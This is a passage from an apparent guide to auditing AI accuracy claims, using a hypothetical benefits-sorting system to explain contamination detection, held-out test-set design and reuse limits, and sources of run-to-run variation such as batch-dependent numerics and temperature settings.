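Researchers measure the quality of these tests with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities and, to set the threshold, comparable items that the model has certainly not seen. False positives are common because the model can assign high probability to unseen text that is short, plain or conventional, as many benefit applications are. The tests can also miss questions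 that the model saw in paraphrase, because the training text used different words.

Reinforcement training can make contamination harder to detect while leaving most of the score inflation in place. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked solutions. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after similar training without the benchmark questions. At this point the loss test had an AUROC of about 75%. A short period of reinforcement training on other problems reduced the AUROC to 61%, and 156 steps brought it close to 50%, which is chance level. After reinforcement training, the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for one that had only clean data throughout.

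Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement training that limits how much a single answer can change the model. Clipping narrows the difference in probability between answers to seen and unseen questions. When they trained without clipping, detection hardly worsened.

Models that already reason well were even harder to check. Training one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on benchmark questions and solutions raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, and most methods for detecting this exposure did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same type, so its confidence no longer distinguished the questions it had seen.

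Contamination can also happen during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this stage rewards successful answers rather than making particular texts more probable, so likelihood tests lack their usual signal. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for changes in the model's internal representations and report better detection than with output-based methods. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely have.

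### Asking the model to supply missing text

An auditor with ordinary access can hide part of a test question and ask the model to complete it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can guess a withheld answer option. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options, probably because the visible ones followed a pattern. The success rate on new questions therefore gives a useful estimate of the test's false-positive rate.

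Chen and colleagues used a more gradual version on SWE-bench Verified. Experts revealed each bug report piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details they had not yet shown. Every model did so on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it reproduced parts of the actual fix or the hidden tests. Reproducing the fix is stronger evidence that the model has seen the task than naming the affected file, because a good programmer might infer the file.

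Finished answers are harder to interpret as evidence of memorisation. *DDBench* (2026), a test of debugging skills, compared 204 successful fixes with the published ones and found that 160 shared at least one line with the published version. Competent programmers fixing the same bug will often write some of the same code, so the paper reported no strong evidence of memorisation but did not rule it out.

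This method misses models that benefit from training on an item but cannot recite it, as is likely when they saw only a paraphrase. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on contaminated reasoning models, a method based on verbatim completion had average AUROCs of only 50% to 57%. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes the reverse, in which models had memorised a fix but failed the task because they applied it in the wrong place. For the benefits system, the auditor would need to query the underlying model, because the system itself returns only a category.

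### Comparing items from before and after the training cutoff

Items written after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, cannot have been in that data. A lower score on them than on older items may indicate contamination. This comparison needs only ordinary access to the model, reliable dates and a cutoff that covers every stage of training. It remains useful after reinforcement training because it compares scores rather than looking for signs of memorization.

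Newer items may be harder, so the system could do worse on later applications without any leak, for example if the benefit rules changed in 2026. Small differences are also hard to detect. With 250 applications on each side of the cutoff and accuracy near 93%, the 95% margin for the difference is about ±4.5 points, so the 3-point inflation in the earlier example could easily go unnoticed. New applications also offer little protection against paraphrase-like leaks if they closely resemble older ones.

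Comparing older models with newer ones on the same items works even less well. Xiao and Cheng found that for 9 of 11 benchmarks, none of the 12 models they examined was old enough to have avoided exposure to the test questions. In a larger group of 69 models, the few unexposed ones were much weaker than the rest. The estimated effect of exposure on one benchmark was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the items.

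### Does contamination matter if a model generalises well?

Some evidence suggests that leaked test questions often have little effect on results. The best models in the GSM1k study did about as well on new problems as on old ones, and Zhang and colleagues thought those models had probably learned arithmetic well enough that any leaks made little difference. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models (rank correlation 0.997).

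But a stable ranking does not make a declared accuracy figure correct. If every model gains 3 points from having seen the test questions, the order stays the same and each provider's figure is 3 points too high. The 47 models were also from earlier generations, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

A more serious difficulty is that training on some of a test's items can raise a model's accuracy on the rest of the test without raising it much elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. They included 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR ended 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. In a separate experiment with larger gains, accuracy on another set of detective stories stayed flat. This is weak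 evidence that nothing transferred, because the model scored close to chance on those stories. In programming, training on duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on a related test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

The population that the claim covers determines whether such a gain is misleading. If the provider trains on thousands of past applications and the system gets better at the applications that offices will receive, the improvement is real and belongs in the accuracy figure. If the system gets better mainly at the style of one test set, the figure is too high. Testing on fresh applications from the offices can distinguish the two cases, whereas the system could score well on that test set, or on unused items from the same source, in either case.

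### What an auditor may infer

A positive result supports the conclusion that the model was exposed to test material, as long as the method gives negative results on comparable items that the model cannot have seen. It does not prove that the provider cheated or that the score is inflated. Zhang and colleagues note that one family of models had a few GSM8k problems in its training data but showed almost no drop in accuracy on GSM1k. The auditor should treat the declared 92% as unsupported by that test and measure the system's accuracy on new items. Deleting the flagged items and recalculating is a weaker remedy, because paraphrased leaks may remain and the items left may be easier or harder than the full set.

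A negative result is strong evidence against a leak only if the method usually detects leaks. Under standard conditions, Xiao and Cheng's method detected 75% of models trained on the original test items and produced no false positives, but there were only two clean controls. If an auditor initially considers such a leak as likely as not and assumes a false positive rate of zero, a negative result lowers the probability from 50% to 20% (0.5 × 0.25 divided by (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1)). The method detected no leaks of paraphrased test items, so a negative result leaves the probability of that kind of leak at 50%.

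An auditor can report that a particular method found no sign of a particular kind of contamination, but not that the test is uncontaminated. Reinforcement training can erase the signs of contamination but leave the score inflated, so even several negative results cannot replace a test on applications that neither the provider nor the model has had access to.

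## Building and guarding a held-out test set

A held-out test set consists of items that neither the developer nor the model can access before the test. For the result to be useful, the items also need a known relation to the cases that the accuracy claim covers. If someone picked 500 items because they looked typical, the score would apply to those 500 and perhaps to little else, even if the items had stayed secret.

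### Drawing items from real cases

The builders first write down the intended use, for example sorting new applications to the country's benefits offices. They then list the real cases closest to that use, and this list is the sampling frame. In the example, it could contain the 40,000 applications that the offices received in the first half of 2026, minus any that the provider could access during development. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, also recommends building a dataset that represents the task.

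Next, a computer draws 500 applications at random from the frame, each with the same chance of selection. Taking the first 500 by date, or letting staff choose, could favour one season, one office or neatly written applications. The builders should save the frame, the program and its random seed so that an auditor can repeat the draw.

Some applications will be unusable, perhaps because a scan is unreadable or caseworkers cannot agree on the right category. The builders should record every exclusion and its reason, because the cases they drop are probably harder than average. They can also use the number of exclusions to calculate how much the accuracy figure could change. If they exclude 5% of applications and the system is 93% accurate on the rest, its accuracy on all applications is between 88.4%, if it gets every excluded one wrong, and 93.4%, if it gets every excluded one right.

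A simple random draw includes few rare cases. A category that makes up 2% of applications would supply about 10 of the 500 items. With stratified sampling, the builders can draw extra items at random from small or difficult groups, called strata, as long as they correct for this in the overall score.

### Weighting the score back to the real mix

Suppose applications that mention only one kind of need are easy to sort and the rest are hard. Easy applications make up 70% of the sampling frame but 90% of the items in a badly planned test.

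| Stratum | Test items | Right | Accuracy | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 432 | 96% | 70% |
| Hard | 50 | 38 | 76% | 30% |

The raw score is 470/500, or 94%. To estimate accuracy on the real mix, the tester multiplies each stratum's accuracy by its share of real cases and adds the results:

weighted accuracy = Σ_h W_h × a_h = 0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 76% = 90%

Here W_h is the share of real cases in stratum h and a_h is the observed accuracy there. Both scores come from the same 500 answers, but the raw score is above the declared 92% and the weighted score is below it.

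The weighted score is also less precise, because 30% of it depends on only 50 items. With one run per item, its standard error is √(Σ_h W_h² a_h(1 − a_h)/n_h), where n_h is the number of test items in stratum h, which comes to 1.9 percentage points. With 350 easy and 150 hard items, the standard error would have been 1.3 points.

The builders should decide how to classify cases as "easy" or "hard" before the test, without looking at the system's answers. They also need the correct proportions of easy and hard applications. If easy cases really made up 65% of applications, the weighted accuracy would be 89%. Weighting cannot correct for a biased choice of items within a stratum or for a stratum with no test items.

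### Four ways to keep the items unseen

An auditor can keep a test set private and send the items to the system only when the test begins. This gives the auditor full control over the sampling. But outsiders cannot inspect the items, so faults like those OpenAI found in public coding tests could go unnoticed for longer.

A sequestered environment adds physical protection. The auditor keeps the test items on isolated computers, and the provider brings the model to them. The provider has to be willing to hand over a working copy of the model, which may be its most valuable asset, and the auditor needs hardware that can run it. The auditor should also check that the copy matches the version customers use.

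Using test items dated after the model's training cutoff helps ensure that the model didn't see them in training. This takes relatively little work, especially for a benefits office that receives new applications every month. The protection lasts only until the provider switches to a model with a later cutoff. A few recent weeks may also have an unusual mix of cases, so the tester may need to weight the results.

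Generated variants are the easiest test items to replace, because a program can change the names, amounts and circumstances in existing applications to produce as many new ones as the tester wants. But these variants are no longer random draws from the sampling frame, so a score on them supports a claim about real applications only if the system does about equally well on fresh real ones. Several variants of one original also provide less information than the same number of separate applications.

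For the benefits system, a private random draw from recent applications is the best starting point, preferably run in a sequestered environment.

### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST launched a public programme of this kind in July 2026. Under its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and receive measurements of how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and find out how they compare with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests in its own environment, so the data never has to become public.

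Participation in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is voluntary. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material (*AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*). It posts results for all submitted systems with the submitters' names (*AITE Overview*), so a company cannot submit several models and publish only the best score.

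The programme is still small. NIST plans four phases, starting with a very limited number of outside tests and models and eventually reaching hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. The first three tasks all involve image analysis (NIST, 2026). NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists scores for one example, an open-source model from autumn 2025, on three measures where lower is better.

| Test | Trials | Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) |
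|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome variants | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Weighted combination of two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

In the genome test, the model sees an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of supposed genetic variants, and must decide whether the whole list is correct. Its score is the average of the share of faulty lists it accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, and the example model did slightly worse.

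NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) explains that NIST chose images from difficult regions of the genome because most of the genome contains no variants. The result therefore describes difficult regions. To estimate an error rate for its whole workload, a laboratory would also need images from easier regions and the share of its work that comes from each kind of region.

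NIST warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. A good score on these image tests would not support the 92% declared for the benefits system. NIST plans tasks in natural language processing, and a benefits authority could in principle offer its own applications as a dataset.

### The leak through a hosted model

Many providers offer their models only as an online service, so the auditor has to send every application to the provider's servers in a form the model can read. In the main test, the provider would receive each of the 500 applications five times. If the benefits system relies on another company's model, that company may receive them too.

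The provider does not receive the answer key, but its staff could label the applications themselves and train the next version on them. The applications could also end up in the training data unintentionally, for example if the service automatically stores requests and a later training run uses them.

This leak mostly threatens later tests. The model hasn't seen the items when the first test starts, so that result can be sound unless the provider recognises the test while it is running. A burst of 2,500 requests from an auditor's account is easy to notice, and the provider could use more computation to answer those requests than it uses for customers.

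An auditor can reduce these risks by using an ordinary customer account, spreading the requests out and mixing them with routine traffic. A contract can forbid the provider from storing the applications or training on them, although compliance is hard for the auditor to check. If the model runs on hardware that the auditor or a trusted third party controls, the provider doesn't receive the applications. Otherwise, the auditor should treat them as exposed after one test and use new ones for the next version.

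### Why repeated feedback wears out a test set

A test set can lose its value even if only the auditor's staff read its items, because the scores reveal information about them. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model is no longer independent of the held-out data. The usual standard error calculation assumes that independence.

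The simplest way to overstate accuracy is to pick the best of several versions and report its score on the same test set used to pick it. Suppose the provider tests 20 versions of the benefits system on the same 500 items, and all of them have a true accuracy of 92%. If their errors were unrelated, the best version would score about 94.3% on average, by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation is smaller.

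Adaptive overfitting can inflate scores further because each new version builds on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an attacker can exploit this without any skill at the task. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 500 questions and 100 random submissions, the final score would be roughly 60%, but the score on new questions would still be 50%.

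Honest analysts can also overfit a held-out set by using it to choose attributes. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. As a seemingly sensible check, the analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from the 500 strongest of these scored over 63% on the held-out set.

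### Revealing less with each score

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. For each version, the algorithm compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold comparison, which prevents the analyst from working out exact scores. After returning a fixed number of noisy held-out scores, it stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

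The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than most testers have. The paper's main theorem requires about 26 million held-out items to keep ten answers within 2 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used more relaxed settings.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method is simpler and suits leaderboards, where only the best result so far matters. It releases a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. If the benefits system's best score is 91% and the margin is 1 point, a version that scores 91.6% gets the reply "91%", and one that scores 92.4% gets "92%", rounded to the nearest point. This prevents developers from collecting the tiny differences that the majority-vote attack depends on. A variant sets the margin automatically, at one standard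 error of the difference between the new version's score and the previous best.

With exact scores, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies it by 10. Under the Ladder's guarantee, the error limit grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so the same increase multiplies the limit by about 1.4.

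The protection weakens when a test reports several results at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the number of test items needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, because a version that is not the best overall may still be the best under some weighting of the criteria. They also attacked four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria, using thousands of submissions that randomly assigned each question to one of two models. When the feedback revealed only new overall records, the final submission falsely appeared to be the best in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the feedback revealed the scores on each criterion for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all criteria.

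Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. But a provider of a high-risk system needs accuracy figures for separate groups, and an auditor who returns all of them after every attempt gives developers much more information than a single overall score would.

### How large the effect is in practice

Ordinary reuse has usually done much less damage than these attacks. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Participants could check their progress repeatedly on one part of the test data, while a separate part, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing results on the two parts revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

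Researchers have also rebuilt two heavily used image-recognition tests by closely following the original procedures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet. Adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause, because it should make gains on the old test shrink on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The blog post *train test split* (2025) notes that Ben Recht distinguishes adaptive overfitting from "contextual overfitting", in which the new data differs from the old. These results suggest that the sampling frame matters at least as much to an accuracy claim as limits on reusing the test set.

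In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much tuning on the test set, which textbooks forbid, inflates scores. They trained 36,000 fairly small image and text models. In each trial, they compared 30 training configurations and chose one winner by its score on the test set and another by its score on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same configuration nearly half the time. Model rankings barely changed, and across three of the benchmarks, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between trials for 20 of 24 combinations of model design and benchmark.

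Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively harmless if everyone does it and reports it openly. But choosing the best test score can only raise the reported accuracy, so, as with leaked questions, the figure can be too high even when the ranking is stable. A provider that tries hundreds of prompts on 500 items may inflate its score more than these experiments suggest.

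Moritz Hardt similarly argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. Hardt, who co-wrote the papers on the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle competitions, considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

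Hardt thinks language models have made even the rankings less dependable, because a weaker model may win by having trained on more material similar to the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This could help a buyer choose between models, but it could not verify a provider's declared figure, because the extra training would change the system. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the leaders. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, sums up his opinion of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

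### Who holds the items, how many looks, and when to replace them

The test set should be held by someone who gains nothing from a high score, ideally an outside auditor. A provider that assesses its own system can give the set to a team that does not develop the system and have that team log every access. Developers need a separate set for comparing prompts and settings, so they have no reason to ask for the protected one.

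The safest limit is one use of the test set for each declared figure. If the provider may try again after failing, the auditor should fix the number of attempts in advance, reply only "pass" or "fail", and stop at the first pass. With three attempts allowed, the most developers can learn from the test before their last attempt is that the first two failed. The chance of wrongly passing an inadequate version is then at most three times the chance for one attempt, so the auditor can keep the total at 5% by allowing about 1.7% per attempt.

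Reporting exact scores would undermine this calculation. A test of 500 items with one run each has 501 possible scores, so two attempts can produce about 251,000 combinations of scores, and developers could respond differently to each. Dwork and colleagues prove that k bits of feedback can multiply the chance of a misleading result by up to 2^k. An exact score on 500 items gives about nine bits, compared with one bit for a pass-or-fail reply.

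The auditor should replace the test set when the agreed number of looks has been used up, when developers have seen individual items or detailed results, or when a hosted model has received the items and the provider releases a new version. The auditor should also replace it when the benefit rules or the mix of applications changes, even if the old set has stayed secret. The provider can then use the retired items for development.

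It helps to draw one or two reserve sets from the same sampling frame at the start. If a later version of the system scores much higher on the used set than on an untouched reserve, the cause must be chance, leakage or adaptive overfitting, because the builders collected both sets the same way. With 500 items in each set and accuracy near 93%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points. Reserves also go out of date, so claims about later applications will eventually need a new frame.

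## Measuring how much results change from run to run

A private, freshly drawn test set protects the 93% from leaks, but the same 500 applications can still give a different score each time the system sorts them. The differences have four main causes:

| Cause | What changes between runs | How a tester can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Random token choice | The tokens the decoder draws | Compare normal runs with greedy ones |
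| Numerical differences in serving | The token probabilities, slightly | Keep decoding greedy and vary the load on the server |
| The test environment | Web pages, databases, simulated users | Replay recorded responses |
| Changes to a hosted model | The model or its hidden settings | Repeat a fixed set of items on later dates |

A random seed controls only the token choice. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing. Extra runs average out the effect of random token choice, but they cannot show what the provider will change later.

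### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token, so any difference between runs must come from the probabilities themselves. These differences start with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

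A language model adds up long lists of such numbers for every token. Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. Another customer's request can therefore change the last digits of the benefits system's calculation.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main cause of varying answers. According to its post, which Willison (2025) quotes, batch size varies with the load on the server, which is unpredictable. The company rejected the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because a model's calculations usually contain no step that depends on which processor finishes first. It added that services running on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem as those running on GPUs.

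An experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, supports this account. They ran texts through a very small model twice, one text at a time, and the most probable next token was the same both times at every position. When they ran the same texts in batches of 32, that token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 changes were among the 4.3% of positions where the raw scores of the two leading tokens differed by less than 0.05.

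Tiny numerical differences therefore change which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied. In a case reported by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, so the two runs generated every later token from different text.

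Longer answers have more chances for a token to change between runs. If 0.2% of tokens changed independently, a one-token answer would change in 0.2% of cases, but 500 tokens of reasoning would change somewhere in about 63%. The conclusion often stays the same when the wording changes. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, or 2.5%. A benefits system that names the category immediately should vary less from run to run than one that reasons first.

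### How much hardware and number formats move the score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of which write out long reasoning. They ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They ran all 12 set-ups in each of three number formats, BF16, the somewhat more precise FP16, and the 32-bit FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

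| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point spread on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three answers, because the test has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. MATH500 has 500 problems, the same as the number of applications in the benefits test, and its spread in BF16 was 0.8 to 1.6 points. That is still about as large as the gap between the declared 92% and the observed 93%. The spread in FP16 was usually between those of the other two formats, though one reasoning model varied more in FP16 than in BF16 on AIME'24.

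The texts varied much more than the scores. For the first model in the table, over 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The numerical differences remain when a model draws tokens at random. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined four models on NVIDIA and Huawei processors and found that token probabilities between 10% and 90% shifted noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 100% shifted much less. In the benefits example, the 66.5% chance of "housing" could be slightly higher in one batch than in the next.

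Averaging several random runs seems to keep accuracy differences between set-ups small. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 0.7 on six set-ups. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation between set-ups was 0.6 to 1.7 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.2 to 0.9 points for averages of 64. They attribute most of this spread to numerical precision, but much of it may be ordinary sampling noise. If the results on each problem had a variance of 0.1 from run to run, random token choice alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. For one model, the 64-run averages also varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which would be odd if precision were the main cause.

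### What identical outputs cost

Computing everything in FP32 makes outputs almost fully repeatable, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the low-level routines, known as kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang based on this work, and vLLM, another serving program, has a similar mode. These modes are slow. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token on two models. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed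 deterministic output cut the speed of its entire batch by 56%.

Newer methods cause less slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and processes 15% to 324% more text in the same time than batch-invariant kernels do. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's normal response time, whereas vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubles it. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but stop the batch from influencing which kernel the server picks, with a slowdown of 4% to 17%. All three methods require control of the server, which customers of an online service don't have.

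Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to separate their two most likely tokens more clearly. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on arithmetic problems also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, which makes the method a poor choice for a provider that has to meet a declared accuracy figure.

Repeatable output is useful to an auditor who wants to replay a disputed case, but it can hide how uncertain the model is. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a model that completes a recipe with "eggs" at a probability of 50.0% and "butter" at 49.9%. A deterministic server would answer "eggs" every time, so five identical runs would make the model look certain. If the provider sells a deterministic system, an accuracy test should still measure those deterministic answers, because they are the ones users will get.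 Joshi and colleagues' conclusion that determinism should not be the default goal for language models therefore goes too far for accuracy claims.

### Why lowering the temperature does not make a claim sounder

Testing at temperature zero to make scores vary less can backfire if the system normally uses a higher setting, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller divides the variance of the results into two parts. Between-item variance is how much the chance of a right answer differs from item to item. Within-item variance is how much the result varies when the same item is run again, averaged over all items. For an item with chance x of a right answer, the variance across runs is x(1 − x).

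In Miller's first example, a model answers true/false questions with a single token. At T = 1, its chance x of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The between-item variance, which is the variance of x, is 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x), the variance from resampling the answer to one question, is 1/6. At T = 0, the model always picks the more probable answer, so x becomes 1 where it was above 1/2 and 0 where it was below. Half the questions fall in each group, which raises the between-item variance to 1/4.

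In the second example, the chances of a correct answer at T = 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the mean accuracy is 2/3. Three-quarters of that range lies above one half, so at T = 0 the model gets three-quarters of the questions right.

| | Mean accuracy | Between-item variance | Within-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances from 0 to 1, T = 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| The same questions, T = 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
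| Chances from 1/3 to 1, T = 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 |
| The same questions, T = 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 |

In the first example, the two parts of the variance add up to 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the standard error when each item is run once. With more runs per item, the lower temperature gives a larger standard error, because extra runs shrink only the within-item part. For a test of 500 questions with five runs each, the standard error would be 1.5 points at T = 1 and 2.2 points at T = 0, where more runs would not reduce it.

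The second example is worse, because the test measures the wrong quantity. Users at T = 1 would get 66.7% accuracy, but a test at T = 0 would report about 75%. With 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 71% to 79% and exclude the accuracy users get. As with leaked items, adding questions would not help. The test can also understate accuracy. If the chances of a correct answer were spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, greedy decoding would lower accuracy from 33% to 25%.

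These cases are deliberately simple, and a system that reasons before answering may respond to temperature differently. A test should therefore use the settings that the system's users will have. If the benefits system runs at T = 1, the test should too, and repeated runs can then reduce the within-item part of the variance without changing the system. If it runs at T = 0, the test should use T = 0, even though the between-item variance may be larger.

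Testers can't change the temperature on many current models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studied models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reports that reasoning models do not offer users a temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or the similar top-k, and any values a customer sends have no effect, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that gives access to many providers' models. A tester could therefore request temperature zero and wrongly report that the test used it. People who run an open model on their own hardware can still choose the setting.

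Support for the temperature setting can differ between versions of a model, so testers should check the documentation for the exact version they use. They can also send one difficult application 50 times at a low temperature and 50 times at a high one. If the mix of answers is about the same, the setting may have no effect.

### How much scores vary on current models

*Jais 3* (2026), which documents six open models for Arabic, reports how much scores varied between runs on a wide range of tests. The developers ran each model three times per test, with the same prompts and settings but different random seeds. They used the decoding settings recommended for each model rather than greedy decoding. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below 1 point.

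| Test | Questions | Average standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR-Ar (long documents) | 100 | 3.1 points |
| AraDiCE-Culture (Arab culture) | 180 | 1.3 points |
| ArabicMMLU (school and university exams) | about 14,000 | 0.2 points or less |

On AA-LCR-Ar, one model's standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Most of the difference in spread between these tests comes from their size. The spread between whole runs shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 3.1 points on 100 questions corresponds to about 0.26 points on 14,000, close to what the developers measured. A test of 500 questions would have a spread of about 1.4 points if the within-question variance were similar.

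Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the run scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three runs extends from about half the measured value to about six times that value. A very small value, such as the 0.03 points for one model on ArabicMMLU, is therefore partly due to chance.

The spread between runs is only part of a score's uncertainty, though it is easy to mistake for the whole. Jais-3-32B scored 87.5% on the culture test with a standard deviation of 0.65 points between runs, but the choice of 180 questions alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for accuracy on questions of that kind. If a provider prints "±0.65" beside such a score, the figure covers only how much the score would change if someone repeated the same questions.

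### Agents and the test environment

An agent is a system that works in several steps, using tools such as web search or a database. Its results can vary because a small difference in an early step can change the later ones, and because the environment it works in can change between runs. Suppose a later version of the benefits system looks up each applicant's record before choosing a category. If a caseworker updates the record between two runs, the answer may change even though the model behaved identically.

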